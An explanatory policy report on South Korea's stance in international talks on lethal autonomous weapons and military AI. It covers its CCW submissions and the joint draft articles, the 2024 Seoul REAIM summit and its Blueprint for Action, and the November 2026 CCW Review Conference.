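# South Korea's stance on military AI governance and the 2024 Seoul REAIM summit

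## The forums, the terms and the South Korean bodies involved

South Korea takes part in international talks on limiting the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), and it also develops autonomous military systems. In September 2024 it hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of meetings that produces voluntary commitments. In Geneva, where a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, its diplomats favour prohibiting only those weapons that no one could use lawfully. Its state weapons laboratory, the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), researches autonomy. Diplomacy and research of this kind can be compatible, since a state that expects to field autonomous systems has its own reasons to want rules for them. Whether South Korea's positions and research agree depends largely on what counts as an autonomous weapon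 and on who in the government is responsible for the laboratory.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In a May 2024 submission, South Korea gave a working definition of LAWS as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (attack) targets "without further intervention by an operator". The submission appears in the UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar formula, which several other states have borrowed from.

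South Korea's definition does not mention AI, so a weapon with a simple sensor and a fixed rule for firing could qualify. The definition also concerns what a weapon can do, which may differ from how a crew uses it. A gun with one mode that requires an operator's approval to fire and another that does not would seem to meet the definition, though South Korea did not address that case.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it is flown into a target, because a person steers it and picks the target. The South Korean army is buying 11,265 commercial drones of this kind in 2026 to teach ordinary soldiers to fly them, according to 송 (2026), *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, a Korean press report on the army's manpower plans.

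An AI decision-support system gives its users an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the attack to them. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) describes one at an army exercise in Yangpyeong, east of Seoul, on 14 October 2026. Sensors detected hostile drones, an AI system assessed the threat, and the army then used counter-drone weapons, including a laser and interceptor drones. If the same software had also chosen a drone and fired the laser at it, the combination would have met the South Korean definition. A single human approval can be the only difference between a decision-support system and one that meets that definition, and an approval given by reflex may mean little. Several states argued to the Secretary-General that nominal human input is not enough.

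A missile defence battery that detects an incoming rocket and launches an interceptor by itself identifies, selects and engages a target. Several states nevertheless want to leave such systems out, according to the United Nations report. They argue that the systems are defensive, that their algorithms are deterministic (the same input always gives the same response) and that armies have used them for decades without legal controversy. The Philippines added that interceptors only respond to aircraft and projectiles already on their way. South Korea's submission contains no such exception, although the country has its own layered system against North Korean missiles, the Korean Air and Missile Defense, which ADD helped to design. Read literally, the South Korean definition would cover any part of that system that can fire without an operator.

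### The rules that apply to any weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Precautions in attack are the practical steps a commander must take to avoid or minimize civilian losses, such as checking the target and calling off a strike when the situation changes.

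Some of these rules are harder to build into a machine than others. Distinction is partly a matter of recognising objects, and engineers can measure how often software does that correctly, at least under test conditions. Proportionality requires weighing a military gain against harm to civilians, which has no agreed scale. The difficulty also depends on the setting, since a weapon that carries little risk of error against warships on the open sea might be impossible to use lawfully in a town.

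Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that South Korea joined in 1982, requires states to review every new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it begins at the research stage.

Article 36 is much less specific about how to carry out the review. Russia pointed out in its submission to the Secretary-General that the article prescribes no method and does not oblige a state to publish or share the result. Russia used this to argue against any common review procedure for LAWS. One can accept its reading of the text without accepting that conclusion. In practice, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a state has carried out a careful review, a perfunctory one or none at all.

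### Three forums with different powers

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Each protocol is law for the states that join it, which makes the CCW the natural forum for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. The group has met on LAWS since 2017 and makes recommendations to the treaty's member states. In 2023 those states extended the group's work until 2026 and told it to formulate elements of an instrument.

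Both the group and the member states decide by consensus, so a single government can stop a text. Klare and Liang (2024) report in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that many delegations at the August 2024 session wanted binding restrictions, but India, Israel, Russia and the United States, among others, opposed language they considered too restrictive, and the group agreed on very little. The group had earlier endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019 and included the two-tier approach in its 2023 report, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest. Texts agreed by consensus come slowly and tend to be general, but the major military powers have at least accepted them.

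The First Committee is the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote and resolutions pass by majority, so no single state can block one. The resolutions are not binding, but they can lead to further work. In December 2023 the Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who used it in 2024 to call for a binding treaty by 2026. A majority could also open treaty negotiations outside the CCW. After the August 2024 session produced little, many delegations said they would consider that route, and Brazil argued that consensus should not become an excuse for delay. But a treaty made without the states that build these weapons might not restrain them. South Korea has taken a side in the dispute over forums by calling the expert group the "central and unique forum" for LAWS.

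The REAIM summits are held outside the UN. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, and South Korea held the second with Singapore, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands as co-hosts. The Hague meeting drew delegates from governments, businesses, universities and civil society in more than eighty countries, according to Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024), a Dutch government page. The subject is also wider than in Geneva. According to Klare and Liang, REAIM covers all military AI, including uses unrelated to autonomous weapons, but considers only voluntary measures. Each government can choose whether to endorse the final document, but cannot veto it for the others. Ignoring the document later breaks no law. The Dutch government presents the summits as a step towards eventual international agreements, though the documents could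 not achieve that by themselves.

### Who does what in the South Korean government

The Foreign Ministry speaks for South Korea in these forums. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul, for example, addressed the closing session of the Seoul summit.

The Ministry of National Defense is responsible for policy on military AI. In its reform plan, *Defense Innovation 4.0*, the ministry promised to create a legal basis for defence AI, open a Defense AI Center in 2024 and spend more on research. The legal basis was still missing in October 2026, when the ministry was aiming for a Defense AI Act by the end of the year (이, *국방부, '핵추진잠수함 특별법'·대미 협의 본격화…연내 국방인공지능법 제정*, 2026). The ministry has also created a post of assistant minister to support the development and use of AI and other advanced technology. A draft decree (국방부, *방위사업법 시행령 일부개정령안*, 2026) would give the assistant minister a seat on the committee that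 oversees arms programmes.

The Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) handles military purchasing. The government set it up in January 2006 to bring together purchasing functions from eight institutions. It shares decisions about what the forces need. Bahk (2026) reports in *Korea swaps drone command for smaller agency focused on development, procurement* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff have the final say over drone requirements. Bahk also describes the newest body in the field, the Defense Drone Agency, which has a staff of 100 and opened on 2 November 2026 to coordinate requirements, testing and common standards. The army, air force and marines now operate the drones themselves.

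The Agency for Defense Development (ADD) does the research. The government founded it in 1970, and it had about 3,400 employees in 2023. Its website lists fields from missiles and uncrewed aircraft to command and control. Kwak Ki-ho, who heads ADD's defence AI institute, told an industry audience in July 2026 that adopting AI was no longer a choice for the military but a matter of survival (정, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*).

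The Defense Ministry exercises authority over ADD through DAPA, a ministry agency that funds the laboratory. The ministry is also involved more directly. The Korea Legislation Research Institute lists a separate Act on the Agency for Defense Development among the ministry's statutes, and the Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* (2018) describes how the ministry was tightening its own supervision of ADD to prevent corruption.

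In October 2024 the ministry wanted to go further and cut DAPA out. The Asia Business Daily's *Absorbing Defense Acquisition Program Administration Functions* described a plan to move six DAPA departments, with 81 staff and a budget of about 1.35 trillion won (roughly one billion US dollars), into the ministry, which would then supervise ADD directly. The plan required a change in the law, and opposition lawmakers objected. One of them, Ahn Kyu-baek, who has since become defence minister, said it went against DAPA's purpose. It is unclear whether any part of the transfer went ahead, but either way ADD answers to the Defense Ministry and not to the Foreign Ministry, which makes the commitments abroad.

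### Why South Korea wants autonomy

North Korea is the standing reason. It has nuclear weapons and the missiles to deliver them, and in October 2026 the Defense Ministry was preparing responses to what it called the North's "fortification" of the border. About 22,000 South Korean troops guard the forward line. Song reported that Ahn aims to cut this to about 6,000 by around 2040, subject to reviews at each stage. AI would monitor the fence for anything unusual, and mobile units would respond. This is decision support as defined above, provided that the people in those units still decide whether to shoot.

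The second reason is a shortage of conscripts. Every able-bodied man between 18 and 38 must serve. *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026) gives the Defense Ministry's count of 20-year-old men eligible to serve.

| Year | Eligible 20-year-old men |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 332,000 |
| 2022 | 257,000 |
| 2035 (projected) | 228,000 |
| 2043 (projected) | 120,000 |

The number of recruits will be lower still, because some of these men fail the medical examination, do alternative service or become officers. The group shrinks by about 11 percent between 2022 and 2035, and by almost half in the eight years after that.

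The armed forces are already smaller than planners expected. In 2023 the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state think tank, projected that troop numbers would not fall to about 450,000 until 2033. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) reports that they reached that level within two years. The institute expects fewer than 400,000 troops in 2038 if the system does not change. In 2023 the government dropped its legal target of 500,000 troops, and the ministry now wants career soldiers to make up 63 percent of the force by 2040, up from 40 percent today.

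Machines are supposed to fill much of the gap. The ministry plans to have more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030 and to expand its drone force about thirtyfold by 2040. It has not published the force's current size or the 2040 target, so the multiple is hard to interpret. The army cited the shrinking pool of recruits as one reason for the programme behind the Yangpyeong exercise, in which robots and uncrewed vehicles went ahead of the soldiers.

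A shortage of soldiers is an argument for uncrewed systems, but it supports autonomous ones only with a further step. Drones need pilots and mechanics, and the data they collect needs analysts, as 송 noted. Assigning a pilot to every drone keeps soldiers out of danger but may not greatly reduce the number an army needs. The larger reductions come when one person can supervise several machines at once, which requires the machines to operate with less human direction. The ministry is developing AI-guided drone swarms alongside its purchases of expendable drones.

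## South Korea's position on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva

South Korea has spoken in the Geneva talks since they began in 2014. At the first expert meeting that May, Youngwoon Park, director of the unmanned technology centre at the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), gave a talk on trends in autonomous technology for military robots. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists him among the opening presenters.

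The same organisation reported afterwards, in *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, that "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions was the main common ground. Many delegations told the chair that the idea could be useful. *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* lists South Korea among the speakers on LAWS, but South Korea's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General does not use the phrase. South Korea may have moved away from meaningful human control, or it may never have asked for it. No text of a South Korean statement from 2014 or 2015 has turned up that would show which.

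### The May 2024 submission

South Korea set out its position in May 2024, in the submission that contains its working definition of LAWS. It said that new technology could help protect civilians in some circumstances but could also do harm, so states should weigh humanitarian considerations against military necessity. It asked the expert group to formulate prohibitions and regulations by agreeing on what compliance with IHL requires.

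The prohibition would cover weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully. South Korea's examples were weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate. Such a ban would change little, since IHL already forbids these weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. The expert group, which included Russia and the United States, had agreed on almost the same wording in 2019.

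Most of the practical effect would therefore have to come from the rules for all other autonomous weapons. South Korea was less definite about these and called for "continued discussion". The measures it did name were training for military personnel, a responsible chain of human command throughout a weapon's life, and safeguards such as data protection. It also wanted governments to exchange information about their national policies. It took no position on whether the result should be legally binding.

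### The joint draft articles

South Korea pointed to a joint paper that it said defined its basic position well. The paper grew out of *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), which South Korea proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same six states then put their ideas into treaty-like form in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists ten co-sponsors for the 2024 version. Its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists eleven, made up of the original six plus Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. All the co-sponsors other than the United States are US allies.

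South Korea cited the second revision of the 2023 paper. In the first revision, dated 13 March 2023, the most restrictive of the seven articles concerns design. States must not design an autonomous weapon to target civilians or spread terror among them, or one whose attacks would "invariably" cause excessive civilian harm or would not be the responsibility of its commanders and operators. They may develop a weapon only if its effects can be anticipated and controlled well enough to meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality where it will operate.

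The ban covers only weapons that "invariably" cause excessive harm, so it would not cover a weapon that did so in nine attacks out of ten. The draft's articles on use would still forbid commanders to launch any attack they expected to cause such harm, but commanders in the field would make that judgment. A stricter design rule might have prevented them from having the weapon at all.

Other measures apply during development, including rigorous testing, legal review and consideration of possible limits on an operation's target types, area and duration. Developers should also think about how to reduce automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too readily.

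Under the draft, once a weapon is in service, a soldier may rely on its autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful can depend on how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. The commander must intend either to strike military objectives or to operate the weapon inside a location that is a military objective to keep the enemy out. The second case seems to fit weapons guarding a defended border. Precautions may include choosing a time when few civilians are nearby, giving warnings and monitoring the weapon. A commander may also need to consider using an autonomous weapon because it would put civilians at less risk than the alternatives.

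Under the article on accountability, states should train their forces, be able to hold them accountable under domestic law, and report and investigate incidents that may have violated IHL. Operators should get controls they can readily understand and guidance on what the weapon can and cannot do.

The draft formally adds nothing to existing law, because its last article provides that it neither creates a legal obligation nor releases anyone from one. It would be useful as an agreed reading of the law. IHL does not mention automation bias, for instance, and a common understanding that developers must deal with it could influence which weapons armies buy and how they test them. But a government that ignored the reading would be breaking the law only if IHL already required the same thing, and governments disagree about what IHL requires.

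### Whether the law requires a human

In the most contentious sentence of its 2024 submission, South Korea wrote that human involvement is "not necessarily a requirement" for a weapon to comply with international humanitarian law. In its view, whether human involvement is needed depends on the case, and the tests are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Missile defence is probably the best example in favour of South Korea's position. When a battery fires at an incoming rocket over open ground, the target is an object, there may be no civilians nearby, and requiring an operator to press a button adds delay without making the attack more discriminating. International humanitarian law does not require a person to approve each shot. The urgency test in the joint draft also supports this position.

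In the example, someone still decided to switch the battery on and in which airspace, so it does not show that a weapon can comply without human involvement. The draft articles also assign the proportionality assessment to a commander, so a weapon that nobody had assessed could not meet them. South Korea had already accepted a much stronger statement of the human role in 2019, when the expert group agreed that IHL places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines", and that "human judgement is essential" to ensure lawful use. The six states reprinted both conclusions in an annex to their draft.

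These texts are consistent if "involvement" means human action at the moment of attack. South Korea would then require human judgement in planning and command, and reject only the idea that a person must always intervene once the weapon is running. Its demand for a chain of command supports this interpretation. However, the sentence itself does not limit "involvement" in this way, and a government that wanted to reduce human involvement further could quote it.

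The dispute with treaty supporters is then largely about how long an earlier human judgement remains valid. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the same law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), it describes the existing rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) as technology neutral, so they apply to autonomous weapons even though IHL never explicitly mentions them. But since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. Proportionality assessments show the difficulty of relying on an earlier judgement. A commander might reasonably judge at noon that a road is empty of civilians, but if the weapon can wait until evening and select when to fire, that judgement may no longer hold.

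According to the United Nations report, states told the Secretary-General that to keep control, a person would need, among other things, enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the power to limit targets, time and area, and the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025), Article 36, a group that campaigns for a treaty, objected that the expert group's working draft placed no clear duty on users to understand a system.

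The draft articles that South Korea supports include many of these limits, but mostly as things that developers should consider or that precautions "may include". Treaty supporters want to turn them into duties. South Korea has a good case that IHL does not require human approval of every engagement. Its case is much weaker for weapons that search a wide area for hours, because a commander cannot meaningfully assess their use without limits on time and place.

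In its submission, Russia also dismissed "meaningful human control" and "forms and degrees of human involvement" as notions with generally no legal bearing, but it wanted humans to be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon. Unlike South Korea, it saw no convincing grounds for any new restrictions on LAWS.

South Korea itself expresses more support for human involvement when it discusses military AI in general. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, it wrote that "appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained" in developing, deploying and using such AI, including through measures on human judgement and control over force. The two texts need not contradict each other, because a government can favour human involvement as policy while believing that the law does not require it. Treaty supporters want the requirement in law partly because a government can drop a policy more easily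 than a legal duty.

### The resolutions in New York

The First Committee approved a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems each year from 2023 to 2026, the last with 163 states in favour. According to the United Nations record, Austria and fifteen other states introduced the 2024 draft, and twelve more added their names. Neither South Korea nor the Netherlands was among them.

The 2024 resolution provided for informal consultations in New York, open to countries outside the CCW. In a working paper that November, the Republic of Korea (2024) said it looked forward to the consultations contributing to the expert group's mandate. It called the group "the most appropriate forum" for rules on LAWS. For its views on the consultations, it referred to an explanation of vote it had delivered jointly with other states. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations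 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists South Korea as a speaker in May 2025.

A year later the Republic of Korea (2025) pointed to another joint explanation of vote and repeated that future discussions should stay within the CCW. A joint explanation can accompany a vote in favour, a vote against or an abstention, and the papers do not record how South Korea voted in any of the four years. They do show that it accepted talks in New York as support for the Geneva talks but did not want them to replace Geneva.

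### The contrast with the Netherlands

The Netherlands, South Korea's partner in the REAIM summits, also wants to keep discussions on autonomous weapons in the CCW, but it supports a binding protocol there, while South Korea has backed non-binding articles. Both governments endorse the distinction between weapons to prohibit and weapons to regulate, so they can agree on much of a text while disagreeing over whether it should be binding.

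The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the expert group during its 2024–2026 mandate. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement from the Netherlands' mission in Geneva, he called the mandate a "carefully crafted formula". It required the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same text.

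In 2025, South Korea resubmitted the draft articles with the United States and nine other states, while the Netherlands signed a working paper on the "human element" with ten European states. In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) declared on behalf of 42 treaty members that the group's rolling text, the chair's regularly revised draft, was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The 42 included all ten of the Netherlands' partners on the human element paper, but neither South Korea nor any other sponsor of the draft articles.

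The Netherlands did not sign either, perhaps because its ambassador was the chair, but that reason did not apply to South Korea. In 2024 South Korea had praised the rolling text as "highly valuable and constructive", but in its November 2025 paper it warned against "hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". It did not say which states it had in mind. The warning seems aimed at those that wanted to move to negotiations, although South Korea also urged everyone to redouble their efforts on the text.

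By then the text contained much that South Korea could accept. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, characterizes LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to South Korea's own definition. Agreement on any part of the text was provisional until all of it was settled.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

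South Korea's case for the CCW depends on who belongs to it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the American delegate said the CCW had the necessary legal, military and technical expertise and "all of the key countries". Japan's ambassador argued that rules would be effective only with consensus among the treaty's 128 members, including the major players. Both statements are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

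Critics object that any of those major players can block the others. Panama's delegate complained at the same meeting that states had turned consensus into a power of veto, and Sri Lanka's said that consensus should not stand in the way of progress. In 2021 the experts had already failed to agree on a substantive report, largely because of opposition from Russia and a few others, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. South Korea also expressed "deep regret" in its 2025 paper that recent annual meetings had fallen short of their purpose and that the latest had shrunk to a single day. In the same paper, it hoped for an end to the "political impasse" and condemned Russia's war against Ukraine.

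The experts achieved more in September 2026 than in 2021, adopting by consensus a report that included a set of elements for an instrument. The United States, Austria and New Zealand welcomed it. But reaching consensus seems to have required weakening the text. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites anonymous sources who said that American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the final fifteen hours and deleted wording that required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner.

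The draft articles that South Korea sponsors with the United States require effects that people can anticipate and control, and "adequate reliability" in directing force at military targets. If the account is right, the United States helped to remove very similar requirements from a consensus text. The wording is not identical, and a government may accept a phrase in a paper that creates no obligations but resist it in a text that might become a treaty. Even so, the episode suggests that South Korea cannot count on its co-sponsors to defend the draft's stricter parts.

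The Review Conference met from 16 to 20 November. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) had described the conference's task as considering what could form the basis of a future instrument. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly called the conference the clearest path to negotiations on a binding instrument. Austria, New Zealand and Sri Lanka wanted it to open those negotiations. France asked for a mandate to discuss a future instrument, while the United States asked for one that built on the experts' report.

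The conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes further than the old mandate, which required them only to formulate elements of one. The new mandate still left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

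The year's events partly supported both arguments about the forum. The major powers stayed in the process and accepted a common text, but they appear to have weakened it, and twelve years after the first meeting they had not agreed to make it binding. The evidence suggests that the CCW is useful for finding out what the military powers will accept. There is less reason to expect strict rules from it unless those powers change their minds.

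No record was found of what South Korea said at the 2026 expert sessions or at the Review Conference. The outcome is close to what South Korea asked for in its earlier papers: work will continue in the CCW by consensus, with no decision yet on legal form. The Netherlands got the forum it wanted but not the commitment to a binding protocol.

If the experts deadlock again, treaty supporters may try to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way, and South Korea has joined neither. The 163 votes in New York suggest wide support for a treaty, though voting for a resolution does not commit a government to joining it.

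## The 2024 Seoul summit, the Blueprint for Action and the UN resolutions that followed

While the expert group in Geneva argued over the legal form of any rules, South Korea and the Netherlands ran a separate process on military AI that produced only voluntary commitments. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the first REAIM summit to a 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament that called on the government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons.

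### From The Hague to Seoul

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. (Lee's early Reuters report on the Seoul meeting, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, wrongly places the first summit in Amsterdam.) About 2,000 delegates came, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), which also announced a Global Commission to study how states should govern military AI. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states supporting the summit's Call to Action, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), put the number at more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*.

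In most of its 25 points, the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) recognises a problem or invites others to work on it. One of its firmest commitments is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using AI. It also warns that adopting AI too late may leave a state behind militarily, and that adopting it before proper testing may cause accidental harm. It never mentions weapons, including nuclear weapons, and does not name IHL. This vagueness probably made it easier for the United States and China to endorse the same document.

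Regional consultations followed in 2024. Singapore hosted the Asian one in February with South Korea and the Netherlands, and representatives of 15 countries took part, according to *Dr Ng* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2024). Singapore was also one of South Korea's four co-hosts at the second summit, in Seoul on 9 and 10 September.

Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald report, says 1,952 people from 96 countries attended, 38 of them at ministerial level. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the summit together. The foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) describes three panel discussions, 47 breakout sessions and a ministerial roundtable of more than 90 states. Korean companies demonstrated military uses of AI in the hotel lobby. The ministry wrote that these companies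 had learned about responsible development and promoted their products to foreign visitors, so South Korea was also using the summit to help its arms industry.

### What the Blueprint commits states to

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has 20 paragraphs in three parts, on the effects of AI on peace and security (1 to 6), responsible use (7 to 12) and future governance (13 to 20). The opening phrase "we invite all stakeholders" introduces every paragraph, so even the verb "commit" is formally part of an invitation, which a government accepts by endorsing the document. The verbs used in the paragraphs still differ in strength.

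| Paragraph | Verb | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Recognize | Uses of AI that may deserve particular attention |
| 5 | Stress | Human control over decisions on nuclear weapons |
| 7 | Affirm | Compliance with international law |
| 9 | Acknowledge | Six principles of responsible use |
| 10 | Commit | Further discussion of testing, oversight and training |
| 11 | Encourage | Legal review procedures and exchanges between states |
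| 12 | Stress | Compatibility of responsible use with research |
| 16 | Commit | Cooperation on capacity-building |
| 18 | Recognize | A "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance |
| 20 | Commit | Continued dialogue |

The Blueprint uses "commit" three times, always for talks or cooperation. In paragraph 10, states promise to discuss measures such as testing protocols, national oversight and accountability frameworks, but they do not promise to test their AI systems. Paragraph 11, on legal reviews of weapons, is weaker than existing law for many of the endorsing states, since Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol already requires these reviews. It could still influence states outside the protocol, or members whose reviews are careless.

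The strongest wording is in the principles in paragraph 9. AI applications should be ethical and "human-centric" (a), and military AI must comply with national and international law (b). Humans remain responsible for the effects and can never transfer that responsibility to machines (c). Safeguards should reduce malfunctions and bias (d), states need to maintain appropriate human involvement (e), and users should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust a system's outputs (f). Principle (b) adds nothing to existing law. Principle (c) extends to all military AI what the Geneva experts agreed for autonomous weapons in 2019. Principle (f) may be the hardest to meet, because even specialists often cannot explain why a complex AI model produced a particular output. The paragraph calls for continued efforts to improve explainability.

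Paragraph 4 covers much more than the Geneva talks do. Besides AI-enabled weapons, it lists decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Paragraph 5 calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the paragraph would seem to cover software that filters early-warning data for a president as well as software that could launch a missile.

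Two other paragraphs protect states that are developing military AI. Paragraph 12 says that work on responsible AI can go on alongside research, development and experimentation and does "not hamper" them. It states this as fact, though a serious testing requirement would slow some projects down. In practice, this wording makes the Blueprint a poor basis for demanding that a laboratory stop its work. Paragraph 18 is similarly cautious about future rules, which it says should keep pace with the technology.

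Compared with the Call to Action, the Blueprint adds material on nuclear weapons, international humanitarian law, legal review and the use of force. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the process was moving from shared understanding "more towards action". Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that he also said the Blueprint laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make. But the Blueprint itself notes only that states need to identify, assess and address the risks.

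### Human involvement as policy and as law

In Seoul, South Korea endorsed paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint for Action, on maintaining appropriate human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI. This policy commitment is compatible with its May 2024 claim that IHL does not necessarily require human involvement. Governments often hold their forces to stricter rules than the law requires, for example by limiting air strikes that would be lawful.

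The Blueprint does not define "appropriate", the word that determines how much stricter 9(e) is. Because the paragraph covers use as well as development, it seems to exclude a weapon that nobody decides to use. However, a commander's decision to switch on a weapon and leave it running for a week might satisfy it. On that reading, 9(e) would permit nearly everything South Korea's legal claim permits. But the paragraph also mentions "human judgement and control over the use of force". If that means someone must be able to influence each attack, South Korea would have to give up some weapons it considers lawful. South Korea has not said which reading it accepts.

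The two texts also differ in scope. Paragraph 9(e) applies only to AI, so it leaves out the simple sensor-triggered weapons that could meet South Korea's definition of an autonomous weapon.

A real conflict would arise if South Korea fielded an AI weapon without human involvement in its use and argued that the law did not require any. That argument might succeed in a legal dispute, but the weapon would still breach the policy commitment.

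Some governments describe the commitment as stronger than it is. A summary by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists "meaningful human control" among the Blueprint's principles, but the phrase does not appear in the Blueprint.

### Who endorsed the Blueprint

South Korea's Foreign Ministry reported on 12 September 2024 that 61 states had endorsed the Blueprint for Action. Later that autumn, South Korea told the First Committee that 63 had, presumably because two more had joined. The endorsers included the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan and Ukraine. India and Israel attended without endorsing, and the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*.

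China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial roundtable but did not endorse the document, and its officials gave no reason. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the delegation had explained China's principles. Fox News reports that she pointed to the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which President Xi Jinping launched in 2023. At the summit, the head of the delegation called on all countries, "especially the major powers", to act prudently, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024).

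Outside observers have suggested several motives. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* points to paragraph 5. That fits the timing, since China had endorsed the Hague text, which did not mention nuclear weapons. But China also declined to endorse the 2026 summit document, which has no nuclear paragraph, so this can hardly be the whole explanation. The Asia Pacific Foundation suggests that China did not want to restrict itself while competing with the United States, and that it prefers UN-led frameworks to those it sees as dominated by the West. The UN record gives some support to the preference for UN-led frameworks, since China did not vote against the Korean-Dutch resolution in 2025.

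### The argument over voluntary rules

A voluntary text can attract governments that would stay away from a treaty. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that moving too fast could put many countries off. A voluntary text can also cover systems that armies already use, such as decision-support software, which the talks on autonomous weapons do not cover. An army can adopt a better testing procedure without waiting for a treaty to be ratified. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, identified nuclear control, legal review and data governance as the points with the most potential for developing norms (RSIS, 2025).

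However, the Blueprint sets no deadlines, does not require states to report, and creates no body to check what they do. Outsiders would therefore have difficulty telling whether a government that endorsed it had changed its procedures. Brekelmans raised the problem himself when he asked how to deal with the fact that "not everyone is complying".

Making the rules binding would only partly solve this, as the secrecy around Article 36 reviews shows. It might be more useful for states to disclose more, such as how they conduct their legal reviews and what they do when a system fails. The Blueprint encourages states to exchange good practices but lets them decide what to share.

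### The third summit in Spain

Spain was due to host the next summit in September 2025, but held it in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed the outcome document at the summit, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. South Korea and all four of its Seoul co-hosts are on it, but the United States and China are not. The declaration was the first REAIM document that neither country supported, as RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes.

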